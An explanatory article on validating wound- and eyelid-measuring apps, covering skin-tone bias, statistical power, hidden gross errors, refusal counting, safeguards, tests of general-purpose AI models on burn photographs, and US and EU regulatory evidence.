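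*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* compared the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales with a colorimeter, an instrument that measures colour directly on the skin. The colorimeter was highly precise. Monk ratings were highly repeatable both in person and from photographs, although those from photographs varied with the lighting. The researchers concluded that Fitzpatrick type is not a substitute for skin tone.

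Colour can also be expressed as the individual typology angle (ITA), which Paxton and colleagues calculated for every pixel:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

L* is lightness and b* runs from blue to yellow. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°, while darker skin with an L* of 40 and the same b* has an angle of −34°. The measured values of L* and b* also depend on the camera and the light. Without careful colour calibration, a dim room can make a patient's skin appear darker than it is.

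Software can assign skin tones automatically, but researchers disagree about how accurately. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (Stothers and colleagues, 2025) cites accuracy above 95% for programs that assign Fitzpatrick types. In *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, an automatic method was right at most 20% of the time on the Fitzpatrick scale, but 89% to 92% of the time on the Monk scale.

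Wrong labels make real differences between groups look smaller. In the opening example, the two groups' biases are 12 percentage points apart, but the measured gap would shrink to about 7 points if one patient in five were in the wrong group. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, had three people rate the faces of 90 hospital patients three times on both scales, and the patients also rated themselves. A wound study could repeat its ratings in the same way to check how reliable its labels are. The ratings should be made during the visit, on healthy skin near the wound, because nobody can go back later and use a colorimeter.

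### What is known about wounds and skin tone

There is little direct evidence. Some researchers have compared outlines but not areas, and those who compared areas had very few dark-skinned patients or no suitable comparison group.

*An Enhanced Harmonic Densely Connected Hybrid Transformer Network Architecture for Chronic Wound Segmentation* (Cassidy, Mcbride and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of wound outlines. The team trained a network on 4,717 photographs of wounds on light skin, then tested it on all 342 public photographs of wounds on darker skin that came with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap score was 0.72 on a separate set of light-skinned patients and 0.64 on the darker-skinned patients. The network missed about a third of the wound's pixels on darker skin.

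Skin tone may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets came from different mixtures of image collections, and some collections are harder than others. The same network design, trained differently in an earlier experiment, scored 0.65 on 2,000 foot ulcer photographs, of which at most 68 showed darker skin.

Cassidy and colleagues then raised the score on darker skin from 0.64 to 0.76, mainly by changing how the network handles colour and contrast and by adding artificial training images. They added no real photographs of dark-skinned patients. However, the programs that generated the artificial ulcers had been trained on a collection that also supplied 68 of the test photographs, and this overlap may have raised the score slightly.

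Stothers and colleagues studied psoriasis, where doctors use the area of the rash to choose a treatment. Their networks gave each pixel a probability of being diseased, and the program counted every pixel above a cut-off as diseased. The probabilities were lower on type VI skin, so a cut-off that suited most patients missed some diseased skin. One network's overlap score was 0.48 for type VI and between 0.56 and 0.69 for the other types. A lower cut-off for type VI raised its score to 0.59.

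A tool could plausibly underestimate area in one group this way, but the results are uncertain. Only 16 of the 754 photographs showed type VI skin, and about six of those were in the test set. With a second network, type I scored slightly worse than type VI, and with a third, type VI scored above the overall figure. Separate cut-offs also worsened the results for some other groups.

Overlap scores don't reveal bias in area either, because an outline shifted to one side can overlap poorly but still have the right area. Linden and colleagues measured area with their dedicated handheld imager. In automatic mode, the average error ranged from 3.2% to 7.9% across Fitzpatrick types, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.145). They concluded that the device was accurate "across all skin types".

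The data can't support that conclusion. Only two of the 27 patients had type V skin and two had type VI. Even if errors in those groups varied no more than in the whole study, an average from two patients would be uncertain by about 8.5 percentage points either way. Linden and colleagues say they did not design the study to detect such differences. They also excluded wounds without well-defined borders, the wounds most likely to have low contrast.

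The Arizona study, *Comparison of Wound Surface Area Measurements*, found a significant difference between ruler and app only in patients with dark skin, whose wounds averaged 37.0 cm² by ruler and 22.6 cm² by app. The ruler figure was 64% larger than the app figure in these patients, close to the 58% in the whole study. Their wounds were bigger, so a similar percentage error made a larger difference in square centimetres. The result is therefore not good evidence that skin tone affected either method.

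In *Trial Assesses Automated Wound Measurement Application vs Manual Measurements*, Kaustinen describes a 2023 conference poster on 33 patients with dark skin. An app's measurements of wound area agreed with film tracings by 90.1% on average, with a reported spread of 14.5%. The researchers saw no obvious bias, because earlier studies of the app had found similar agreement. Their study included no lighter-skinned patients, so differences between the studies in wounds, phones or nurses could have hidden or created a gap in agreement between skin tones.

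### Planning the comparison

A non-significant difference is especially weak evidence of equality when one group is small. Suppose a study of the wound app includes 45 patients with lighter skin and five with darker skin, and the app's bias differs by 6 percentage points between the groups. With an SD of 8%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1.6 to 13.6 points, and p is 0.12. The team could truthfully report no significant difference, although the data are compatible with a gap of more than 13 points. A study of this size would detect a true gap of 6 points only about one time in three.

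The same problem occurs in *Wound imaging software and digital platform to assist review of surgical wounds*, a study of photographs that patients took with their own phones. The software detected 70% of separated wounds on light skin and 48% on dark skin. Based on the published intervals, the detection rate on dark skin could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points higher to nearly 50 points lower than on light skin. The study had 166 images of dark skin, but the width of the interval implies that only about 20 showed a separated wound, which is too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

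For measurements, the margin around the difference between two groups' biases is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The table applies this to an SD of 8% and 100 patients in the larger group. The last column shows how uncertain each limit of agreement would be in the smaller group. All these margins are somewhat too narrow when the group is very small.

| Patients in the smaller group | Margin for the gap in bias | Margin for each limit of agreement |
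|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±7.2 points | ±12 points |
| 20 | ±3.8 points | ±6.1 points |
| 50 | ±2.7 points | ±3.8 points |
| 100 | ±2.2 points | ±2.7 points |

Recruiting more patients from the larger group hardly narrows the margin of error for the gap between the groups. With 20 patients in the smaller group, the margin would still be ±3.5 points even if the larger group were unlimited. The clinic therefore has to deliberately recruit more patients from the smaller group.

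The clinic can also use an equivalence test for the gap between groups. If it decides in advance to accept a gap of up to 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the gap must lie between −5 and +5. With 50 patients in the smaller group, the observed gap would have to be below 2.3 points. With five patients, the app could not pass even if the observed gap were zero. Each group must also meet the limits for bias and spread in the original claim, because the app could measure both groups equally badly.

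A validation study should report unusable readings separately, as a share of all attempted photographs. Even if all 20 patients in a group get a usable reading, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

The protocol should name a few patient groups in which there is reason to expect worse performance. For the foot ulcer claim, these might be defined by skin tone near the wound, contrast at its edge and ulcer size. For the eyelid claim, they might be defined by age, thyroid eye disease and severity of ptosis. Testing ten unrelated groups at the usual 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A team that chooses its groups after seeing the results can also pick those that performed well.

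The result also depends on how a team groups patients. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), one network's largest gap in accuracy between groups rose from 5.1 to 11.5 percentage points with six skin-tone groups instead of three. Broad groups can hide a problem among patients with the darkest skin, but results for smaller groups vary more by chance, which widens the largest gap even for a fair tool. It also helps to plot each patient's error against measured skin tone or contrast, because this doesn't require dividing patients into groups.

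Patients in every group should be photographed in the same clinics, by the same nurses and with the same phones. If most of the darker-skinned patients attend one clinic with poor lighting, the study can't separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of lighting. When the tool fails for a group, the developer can improve it and test it on new patients, or exclude that group from the claim. Excluding the group keeps the claim honest, but those patients will still be measured with a paper ruler.

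## Finding the failures that average accuracy hides

An app can meet its limits for bias and spread in every patient group and still occasionally give a patient a wildly wrong reading. Such failures are too rare to change an average much, so the tester has to look for them separately.

When a tool fails, it may give no reading, a reading with a visibly wrong outline, or a wrong reading with no visible sign of error. The same fault can lead to any of these, depending on the tool's design. If the reference card is missing, one app may stop and prompt the user to add it, while another may assume a standard distance and display a normal-looking area. The tester should record how each failure appeared as well as what caused it.

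| Stage | Example | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the image | The patient raises a brow, which lifts the lid | Silently, unless someone looks at the face |
| Finding the structure | The network marks a shoe or a toenail as wound | Visibly, if the screen shows the outline |
| Finding the structure | The wound runs off the picture and the outline stops at the edge | Visibly, but it is easy to miss |
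| Determining the scale | A bandage covers the card | As a refusal, if the software checks for the card |
| Determining the scale | The card is nearer the camera than the wound | Silently, because the outline is correct |
| Computing the measurement | The picture contains two wounds and the software measures the wrong one | Silently, if the screen shows only a number |

Most of these failures have happened. Borst and colleagues saw the shoe, the incomplete outlines near the picture's edge and the raised card in their *WoundAmbit* tests. A network tested by Dege and colleagues included part of a neighbouring toe in a foot ulcer, apparently because it misclassified a damaged nail as wound. Eyelid programs make similar mistakes. *Eye Segmentation Method for Telehealth* shows a face on which the software placed two lower-lid landmarks well away from the eye.

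### One thousand photographs

Suppose a clinic's nurses take 1,000 photographs of ulcers and the app rejects 50. Of the remaining 950 readings, 2%, or 19, are grossly wrong, which the protocol defines as an area off by more than 30%. A reviewer looks at every outline and spots 70% of the gross errors, or about 13. The other six go into patients' records as ordinary readings.

A paper about this app would probably report its average error. If 19 readings have gross errors averaging 60% and the other 931 are off by 5% on average, the average over all 950 is 6.1%, compared with 5.0% if there were no gross errors. A reader who sees 6.1% can't tell whether the app is slightly worse for everyone or useless for a few. The SD of the errors rises more, from about 6% to more than 10%, but it doesn't distinguish these cases either. The paper should plot every error and state how many exceeded the preset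 limit for a gross error.

A small study may miss gross errors entirely. If 2% of readings are grossly wrong, a study of 20 photographs has a 67% chance of including none, and a study of 50 has a 36% chance. It takes about 150 photographs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Published averages can hide large errors. *Construction and validation of a multi-function artificial intelligence–assisted system for pressure injury* reports an average error of 5.85% for wound width in a test set of 145, but about 17% of the widths were off by more than 10%. No width was off by more than 5 mm, so the wounds with errors above 10% must have been less than 5 cm wide.

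A mean and an SD are sometimes enough to show that large errors occurred. Linden and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average error of their handheld imager, and its automatic mode passed with 6.6%. If no single error had exceeded 10%, the SD could have been at most about 5 percentage points. The SD was 6.1 points, so some errors were above 10%.

Dege and colleagues published enough detail to show individual failures. They scored outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. One of their two networks had a median score of 0.91 on 20 photographs, slightly better than the other's 0.90. But it scored only 0.17 and 0.38 on two photographs because it missed most of the wound. Assuming everything it marked there was wound, it found about 9% of one wound and 23% of the other. The second network never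 scored below 0.68.

A clinic that wanted to avoid gross failures would have chosen the wrong network if it had relied on average length error, because the network that produced the two bad outlines had a smaller average error than the steadier one.

### Counting the refusals

In the example, 98% of the app's readings are free of gross error, but only 93.1% of the 1,000 photographs produced such a reading. The second figure is closer to a nurse's experience. It is also harder to inflate, because a developer can raise the first by making the app refuse more photographs.

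*MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025), a set of measuring tasks on medical scans, reports two kinds of result to account for images without a usable answer. The average error covers usable answers only, but the share of measurements within 10% of the truth is calculated over all the images, so an image without a usable answer counts as a miss. A wound study can report both.

Exclusions before the analysis need the same treatment. Dege and colleagues excluded half of their photographs because they had severe artefacts, lacked a scale, showed only part of the wound, or showed wounds hidden by dressings or debris. This makes sense in a study of how well a network measures good photographs, but a clinic will also get bad ones, and it needs to know how often this happens and what the app does with them.

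Apps also tend to refuse photographs of the patients who are hardest to measure. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photographs show wounds with faint or ragged edges, and the app refuses 32 of these but only 18 of the other 900. The overall refusal rate is still 5%, but patients with difficult wounds lose almost a third of their readings. PeriorbitAI's many missing readings in thyroid eye disease followed this pattern.

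Some patients can't be photographed, so the software never assesses them. In *Multimodal large language model versus emergency physicians for burn assessment*, Aykut, Karayıl and colleagues (2026) could not take standard photographs of five people with extensive deep burns because they needed intensive care immediately. The study's results therefore don't apply to these patients, for whom burn size mattered most.

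A validation report should give the number of eligible patients, photographs attempted, photographs refused, readings produced and readings corrected by hand. If nurses retake refused photographs, the report should also include how many attempts they needed, because an app that needs four attempts is a burden on a busy ward.

### Safeguards and their costs

The earliest safeguard is to check the photograph. In *Beyond Blur*, Engel (2026) built a filter for skin photographs that people take at home. It detects the fine surface texture of skin, which disappears when a picture is blurred or badly lit, and combines results from up to three views. Engel set the filter to accept at least 90% of usable cases, then compared its decisions with those of three dermatologists.

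| Cases | Usable cases rejected | Unusable cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists disagreed about usability | 23 of 231 | 50 of 100 |
| Dermatologists were unanimous | 18 of 312 | 7 of 45 |

A stricter setting would have stopped more unusable cases but rejected more usable ones. Engel preferred a lenient setting, because a wrongful rejection may keep a patient from care, while a poor picture mostly wastes a doctor's time. The balance is different for a measuring app, where a poor picture may produce a wrong number that no doctor examines. "Usable" here also meant fit for diagnosis, and a picture sharp enough to diagnose a rash can still have a card too crooked or a tilt too steep for measurement.

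Among the unanimous cases, the filter accepted 93.5% to 95.0% of the usable ones in each of three skin-type groups. The similar rates are encouraging, but the group with the darkest skin had only 31 cases.

Automatic quality checks can reject unexpectedly many images when applied to a new kind of photograph. Lin, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs*, ran such checks on 974 face photographs from published papers and excluded 665, including 380 for low resolution. Of the 512 photographs that reached face detection, the software found no face in 203, or 40%. Journal pictures are often small and may show only part of a face, so a clinic would see different rates and should measure its own before relying on such a check.

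An uncertainty estimate is meant to catch photographs that look fine but that the network can't segment reliably. One method is to shift the probability cut-off above which a pixel counts as wound. If the network's predictions are confident, the area barely changes, perhaps from 8.2 to 8.6 cm². If the same shift changes the area from 5.1 to 9.9 cm², the app should flag the reading.

Another method is to compare several networks. Dege and colleagues trained five copies of each network on different parts of their data and marked a pixel as wound if at least three copies did. They used the vote to get a steadier outline, but a large spread between the five copies' wound areas could also warn of an error. This check won't catch a mistake that all the copies make. Both of the outlines that missed most of the wound came from such a vote.

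The tester can check whether the flags are useful. Suppose the app flags the most uncertain 95 of its 950 readings, and these include 12 of the 19 gross errors. Flagging 95 readings at random would have caught about two, so the app's uncertainty estimate is informative. However, 83 of the reviews would be unnecessary, and seven gross errors would go unflagged. Those seven may be more dangerous than before if staff learn to trust any reading without a flag.

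Displaying the outline is easy and lets a person see when the software has included a shoe or a nail, or missed half of a wound. It doesn't reveal a wrong scale, because a scale error doesn't change the outline. The screen should therefore also show where the software found the card, and preferably a grid of one-centimetre squares over the skin. If the scale were wrong, the squares would look too large or too small beside a toe.

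A range check compares each new reading with the last one, but its threshold is hard to set. An ulcer that loses 53% of its area in four weeks shrinks by about 17% a week. If each reading has a 7% error and the app flags any weekly fall of more than 20%, it will flag more than a third of the readings from ulcers healing at that rate. Raising the threshold to 40% removes nearly all these false alarms, but if the app leaves a quarter of the wound out of its measurement, the area will appear to have fallen by 38% and the app won't flag the error.

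The check also can't help at the first visit, and it misses errors that recur every time. It flags patients whose wounds really are changing fast, so a flag should prompt a second photograph and a look at the wound. If staff keep retaking the photograph until the reading matches last week's, they will hide the deterioration they are supposed to detect.

Some sudden changes in a measurement come from the photograph instead of the patient. Lin and colleagues developed a score for how similar two photographs are in lighting, colour, sharpness and head position. A surgeon could use something like it to check whether an eyelid only appears higher because the patient raised their chin. The score did well at separating real before-and-after pairs from pairs of unrelated patients, but that is an easy test, and the researchers have not yet compared the score with expert judgement.

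The last safeguard is manual correction. Staff can correct the outline when the app has missed part of the wound, but this takes time and brings back the differences between people that automation was supposed to remove. The software should store both the app's outline and the corrected one, so that the tester can report accuracy before and after correction and count how often staff made corrections.

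### Whether reviewers notice

The 70% detection rate in the example was invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Two gross errors would reach the records if reviewers caught 90%, and eleven if they caught 40%. Reviewers may also correct an error only partly. Someone who would have traced 8 cm² without help may see an outline of 10 cm², think it slightly too large, and trim it to 9 cm². Overreliance covers both accepting a wrong reading and being pulled part of the way towards it.

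In the study by Linden and colleagues, the automatic and manual modes were similarly accurate. This is somewhat reassuring, because the automatic mode should have been less accurate if the clinicians had accepted many bad borders. But the comparison can't show how they handled the few worst borders, and people who know they are in a study probably check more carefully than they would at the end of a shift.

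Other evidence suggests that bad outlines are not always obvious. Dege and colleagues call the outlines on all 20 of their photographs clinically plausible, including, it seems, the two that missed most of the wound. An outline that neatly follows a small part of a wound may look convincing at a glance. In *WoundAmbit*, dermatologists rated 83% to 87% of each network's outlines as good, but Borst and colleagues had specifically asked them to judge the outlines, and left overreliance to future research.

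Evidence from diagnosis is indirect and mixed. Dege and colleagues cite a study in which dermatologists judged skin lesions more accurately when they looked again with a network's help. Aykut and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Both results average over cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, so they don't show how often doctors made errors by following it.

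A clinic can test its reviewers by planting errors. It takes photographs with a well-established reference area, replaces some of the app's outlines with wrong ones, and mixes the photographs into a normal day's work. The reviewers should agree beforehand to occasional tests but not know when they will happen, and nobody should use the planted readings for treatment. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%.

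To measure how much the app's wrong outline influences reviewers, the clinic shows half of them the photograph with the outline and half the photograph alone. Suppose the app's outline encloses 10.0 cm². If reviewers without it trace 8.1 cm² on average and those with it settle on 9.2 cm², the outline has shifted the average more than half of the way to the app's wrong figure. It would then be safer for staff to make a rough estimate before they see the app's reading.

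### Asking a general-purpose model for the size

Anyone can now upload a photograph to a general-purpose AI model and ask how big a wound is. In July 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues tested three of these models on 153 burn photographs, asking each model the same questions five times per photograph through its ordinary web page (*Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, 2026). They asked what percentage of the picture was burned skin, and checked the answers by counting pixels in hand-drawn outlines. They also asked what percentage of the whole body the visible burn covered, and checked those answers against the joint judgement of two physicians.

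| Model | Average error, share of picture | Answers within 10 points | Typical range of five answers | Average error, share of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.8 points | 32.5% | 25 points | 2.00 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.3 points | 54.5% | 19 points | 1.82 points |
| Fable 5 | 7.9 points | 70.2% | 5 points | 1.55 points |

The errors in the second column are large relative to the burned skin, which filled only about 18% of the typical picture. The errors for the share of the body are much smaller, but half the burns covered 2.5% of the body or less. Between 70% and 78% of the models' answers were within 2 points of the physicians', but answering "2%" for every photograph would have come that close at least half the time.

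The models' answers also tended towards the middle of the range. The line fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol's answers gives about 17% for a burn filling 5% of the picture and about 49% for one filling 60%. Güler and colleagues write that every model underestimated large burns, but Gemini's fitted line is above the true value for every burn size in the set.

Asking the same question five times and averaging the answers reduced the average error by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, because most of the error was the same each time. Correcting the scale helped Gemini, the least accurate model, more. When Güler and colleagues multiplied its averaged answers by 0.53, its average error fell from 17.8 to 8.3 points. A clinic would need its own reference measurements to find such a factor, and the factor might not suit the next version of the model.

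Consistency is a poor sign of certainty. Fable 5's answers usually varied by only 5 points, yet they were off by almost 8 on average. There were also no refusals to serve as a warning. None of the 6,885 answers that Güler and colleagues collected was missing or invalid.

Doctors use burn size to calculate how much fluid a patient needs. With one common formula, each percentage point of body surface burned adds 320 mL in the first 24 hours for an adult weighing 80 kg. The models' averaged answers could differ from the physicians' by 6 or 7 points, which would change the calculated fluid by about 2 litres.

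Aykut and colleagues tested an earlier model, GPT-5, on 64 burned areas in 52 emergency patients, giving it three photographs of each area and the patient's age, sex, height and weight. They compared its estimates with the median estimates of 18 emergency physicians, using an expert panel as the reference. GPT-5's average error was 1.40 points of body surface and the physicians' was 0.89. GPT-5 easily met the standard the researchers had set in advance for calling it "non-inferior", which was a typical error no more than 3 points worse than the physicians'.

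That margin was generous, given that the physicians' error was under 1 point. The test also used the median difference, which a few bad readings hardly affect. GPT-5's limits of agreement ran from −4.47 to 4.76 points, more than twice as wide as the physicians' (−1.20 to 2.76). GPT-5 was off by more than 3 points on eight burns, while the physicians' median was off by that much on two. But the median of 18 doctors' estimates is steadier than any one doctor's, so the model might compare better with a single doctor on duty.

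Burn depth went worse. GPT-5 classed 13 of the 16 deeper partial-thickness burns as superficial, along with the only full-thickness one.

Indirect evidence from CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray images suggests why these models struggle. Yao and colleagues found that models without special training measured poorly on these images. They then trained their own model, which had a 26.0% error in tumour size. Giving it a tool to do the arithmetic eliminated its calculation errors, but the size error was still 26.3% because the model was marking the wrong points. A chatbot that explains its calculation step by step may therefore be calculating correctly from badly placed points.

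A model can also produce a reasonable size without measuring anything. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, asked 12 models with publicly available weights for the dimensions of household objects in ordinary photographs. The best model came within 10% of the true size on 30.8% of questions. ChatGPT 5.5 reached 36.9% without seeing the photographs, using only the typical sizes of such objects. A model that estimated ulcers this way could be accurate for those of ordinary size but would be wrong for patients whose ulcers were unusually large or small.

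Newer models can still give the expected answer instead of the one the image supports. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, on medical images from which lesions had been digitally removed. The models still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of these images. A small model trained on such altered images did so in only 9.6%, so training can at least partly correct the fault. The models were asked whether a lesion was present, which is easier than measuring its size.

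A clinic that wants to use a general-purpose model for the ulcer claim should validate it as it would any other tool. The clinic should also ask the model each question several times and compare its answers with those it gives when it has the patient's details but no photograph.

### Provoking failures on purpose

In a stress test, the tester writes down the expected response to a known fault, introduces only that fault, and checks the actual response. Borst and colleagues call for such tests with covered, tilted and undetected markers, because only one of their 20 pictures had partly covered markers.

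| Fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| No card in the picture | Refuses and asks for the card |
| Finger covers half the card | Refuses, or stays within the error limit using the visible half |
| Card 20 mm nearer the camera than the wound | Warns if the phone has a depth sensor; otherwise the instructions and the reviewer must prevent it |
| Card printed at 90% of its size | Undetectable from the card alone, so setup must include checking it with a ruler |
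| Wound runs off the edge of the picture | Refuses and asks for a wider view |
| Red shoe, tattoo or damaged nail near the wound | Leaves it out of the outline |
| Healed or healthy skin | Reports that it found no wound and gives no area |
| Two wounds in the picture | Asks which one to measure |
| Dressing covers a third of the wound | Refuses, or asks the nurse to confirm that the whole wound is visible |
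| Blurred or dark picture | Refuses, or stays within the error limit |
| Patient blinks or looks down | Refuses and asks for another photograph |
| Lid covers the centre of the pupil | Gives the value the protocol specifies, such as 0 mm, or reports that it cannot measure |
| Same file submitted twice | Gives the same reading |

When a fault comes in degrees, the tester should increase it step by step. Lin and colleagues did this with 12 photographs, changing blur, brightness, colour, rotation and size through 43 levels in all. With a wound app, the tester looks for the level of blur at which the error exceeds the limit and the level at which the app starts refusing photographs. The check works if the refusals start first. Otherwise, every photograph with blur between those two levels will produce a silent failure.

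The tester should try each fault with several wounds, phones and backgrounds, because one success may be luck. Even an app that handles a fault correctly 30 times out of 30 could fail silently about one time in ten. The tester should repeat the whole list of faults after every software update and add any new ones that appear in incident reports.

Stress tests can't show how common a fault is. An app that fails whenever the card is half covered may be acceptable when trained nurses place the card, but not when patients photograph their own feet. To measure how often a fault occurs, the tester needs consecutive photographs taken by the people named in the claim, with none left out.

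## Assembling the evidence regulators expect

A team that has stated its claim, measured agreement and counted its failures already has most of the evidence a regulator would ask for. Whether a regulator asks for it depends largely on where the app is sold and what the developer says it is for. In the United States, many wound-measuring apps go on sale without the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewing their accuracy, while in the European Union the same apps usually need an outside check.

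### How the stated purpose sets the class

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An app that only stores photographs usually isn't one, but an app that measures a wound usually is, because the law's exemption for software that supports doctors' decisions doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most class I devices register with FDA and list their products, but can start selling them without its permission. Most class II devices need clearance, usually through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Class III devices carry the highest risk and generally need full approval.

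Most wound-measuring cameras are in class I, under the rule for surgical cameras. Innolitics' *FXN · Tape, Camera, Surgical*, an entry in a consulting firm's database of FDA records, reproduces the rule, which defines a surgical camera as a device for recording operative procedures and exempts it from clearance. Using AI doesn't automatically change this. AccessGUDID's *Automated Wound Measurements*, an entry in the US device register, lists an app in the same category, and the register's general description of such software allows for deep learning.

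Despite the exemption, a product with a new purpose or a fundamentally different technology can still require clearance. RegDataLab's *FXN — Tape, Camera, Surgical Class I* lists four wound-measuring products that FDA cleared in this category between 1996 and 2013. A neighbouring class I category covers cameras that measure part of the body without giving a diagnosis. FDA's *TPLC* database of device records shows one clearance there, for LymphaTech. According to Innolitics, the company's product uses an iPad and a depth sensor to measure the size and volume of a body region.

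A stronger claim can move similar software into class II. FDA's *Product Classification* describes a class II category for software that analyses a skin wound and returns its classification, severity or healing potential. An app that displays "8.4 cm²" may be exempt, but one that adds "unlikely to heal" probably needs clearance, even if both use the same photograph and network. Software that infers quantities can also need clearance. Presage Technologies (2026) announced that FDA had cleared its software for measuring vital signs without contact.

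An eyelid app is harder to classify, because eye devices have their own categories. Before designing the study, its developer should ask FDA in writing which class applies.

A developer can also try to keep a product outside device regulation. Griffa, Natale and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Wound Care*, report that the makers of ImitoWound consider it exempt from EU and US device regulation because they intend it for documentation, communication and simple searches. Clinics and researchers may still use measurements from such apps to judge treatment, a purpose the maker may never have claimed or tested. One team used the imitoMeasure app this way.

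Advertisements add to the confusion, because several official-sounding terms mean quite different things.

| Term in a US advertisement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Registered or listed | The company has told FDA that it exists and what it sells |
| Cleared | FDA agreed that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one |
| De Novo | FDA reviewed a new type of low- or moderate-risk device |
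| Approved | FDA reviewed evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually for a high-risk device |
| Breakthrough device | FDA offers the developer earlier advice and faster review, but has not yet judged the product |
| Qualified | FDA accepts the tool for a stated use in studies of other devices |

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also classifies products by their stated purpose, but its software rule, Rule 11, is stricter. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, the developer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities appoint to assess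 devices.

The foot ulcer app would be at least class IIa, because the clinic uses its readings to decide whether treatment is working. A notified body might argue for a higher class, since a neglected foot ulcer can lead to amputation. It might also point out that a wrong reading from the eyelid app could lead to an unnecessary operation. The developer could answer that the eyelid app only determines who sees a surgeon, and that the surgeon examines the patient before operating.

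The regulation requires a measuring device to be accurate, precise and stable enough for its purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of its accuracy. It sets no maximum error for wounds or eyelids, so to show that an ulcer app is accurate enough, a developer needs the kind of calculation that produced the 7% limit.

EU guidance on software separates three kinds of clinical evidence. The developer has to show that the quantity matters clinically, that the software calculates it correctly, and that the software works for the intended patients and users. Published research can establish that wound area predicts healing, but the developer of a new app still needs evidence from the app itself that it measures area correctly and that nurses get good readings with it.

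An AI device that must be assessed by a notified body also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime, so developers still have to prove that their devices are accurate.

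Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 follow older EU directives, which have no equivalent of Rule 11. Much measuring software therefore falls into class I, where manufacturers largely certify their own products, although an approved body must still check the measuring function. The regulator, the MHRA, has said it intends to move more software into higher classes. It accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. A company planning to sell in both the EU and Great Britain will usually save work by preparing the EU evidence from the start.

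### What FDA asks developers to show

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the fullest public description of the evidence the agency wants. It is a draft, and even the final version will contain recommendations, not legal requirements. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that FDA had made finishing the guidance a top priority for the following 12 months. The guidance covers applications to market a device, so the maker of an exempt wound app doesn't have to follow it, but it is still a good checklist for any validation.

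FDA defines the reference standard as the best available representation of the truth. It asks developers to explain how they established the reference, how uncertain it is and how they handled unclear cases. If clinicians provided it, the developer should also describe their qualifications, their instructions, what they could see and how much they disagreed. *WoundAmbit* dropped 13 of 20 wounds because its dermatologists disagreed, a decision that a developer would have to justify to FDA.

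The test data should generally come from clinics that did not supply training data, and the developers should have no access to the test data while building the model. FDA considers one clinic too few in most cases and suggests that three or more in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. Developers who use foreign data need to explain how the patients and their care compare with those in the United States.

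FDA also warns about misleading clues in photographs, such as a ruler that appears only in pictures of melanoma. A network could learn to recognise the ruler instead of the cancer. Similarly, if every training photograph with a card in it also contains a wound, a wound app's network may learn to report a wound whenever a card is present. The tester can check for this by photographing healthy skin beside the card.

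FDA advises that test photographs go through only the processing and filtering that the finished product applies. A developer can leave out blurred photographs, for instance, if the app will reject them in the clinic. Following this advice would change the results of some published studies. The CARES4WOUNDS team excluded 128 photographs after seeing that the app had outlined the wound badly, but the app evidently could not detect those failures itself and so would not reject such photographs in the clinic.

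The FDA wants results for subgroups by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, clinic and equipment, including the brand of camera. The user's skill can matter too. A developer who makes no specific claim about a subgroup needs only a "reasonable" number of patients from it, not necessarily enough for a firm conclusion. A cleared app could therefore have very little evidence for people with the darkest skin.

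FDA says a device that replaces an accepted method of measurement may need a precision study, which tests repeatability and reproducibility. The developer should set clinically justified pass marks in advance, account for every enrolled patient, and record which software version measured each one. If the developer sells a later version, it has to explain what changed and whether the results still apply.

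If a person can correct the app's reading, FDA may want to know how well the person and software perform together, so the ulcer app's developer should report accuracy before and after correction.

The label should give performance figures with confidence intervals, describe the patients in the study and state known limitations. For the ulcer app, an invented example might read:

> Researchers at three hospitals tested version 3 on 150 adults with diabetic foot ulcers of 1 to 20 cm². On average, the app read 2% higher than a film tracing (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 3.4%), and 95% of readings were between 16% below and 20% above the tracing. It gave no reading for 5% of photographs. If the same nurse takes both readings, a fall of less than 18% may be measurement error. Only 12 patients had very dark skin, so accuracy for this group is uncertain. The study included no ulcers that wrap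 round the foot.

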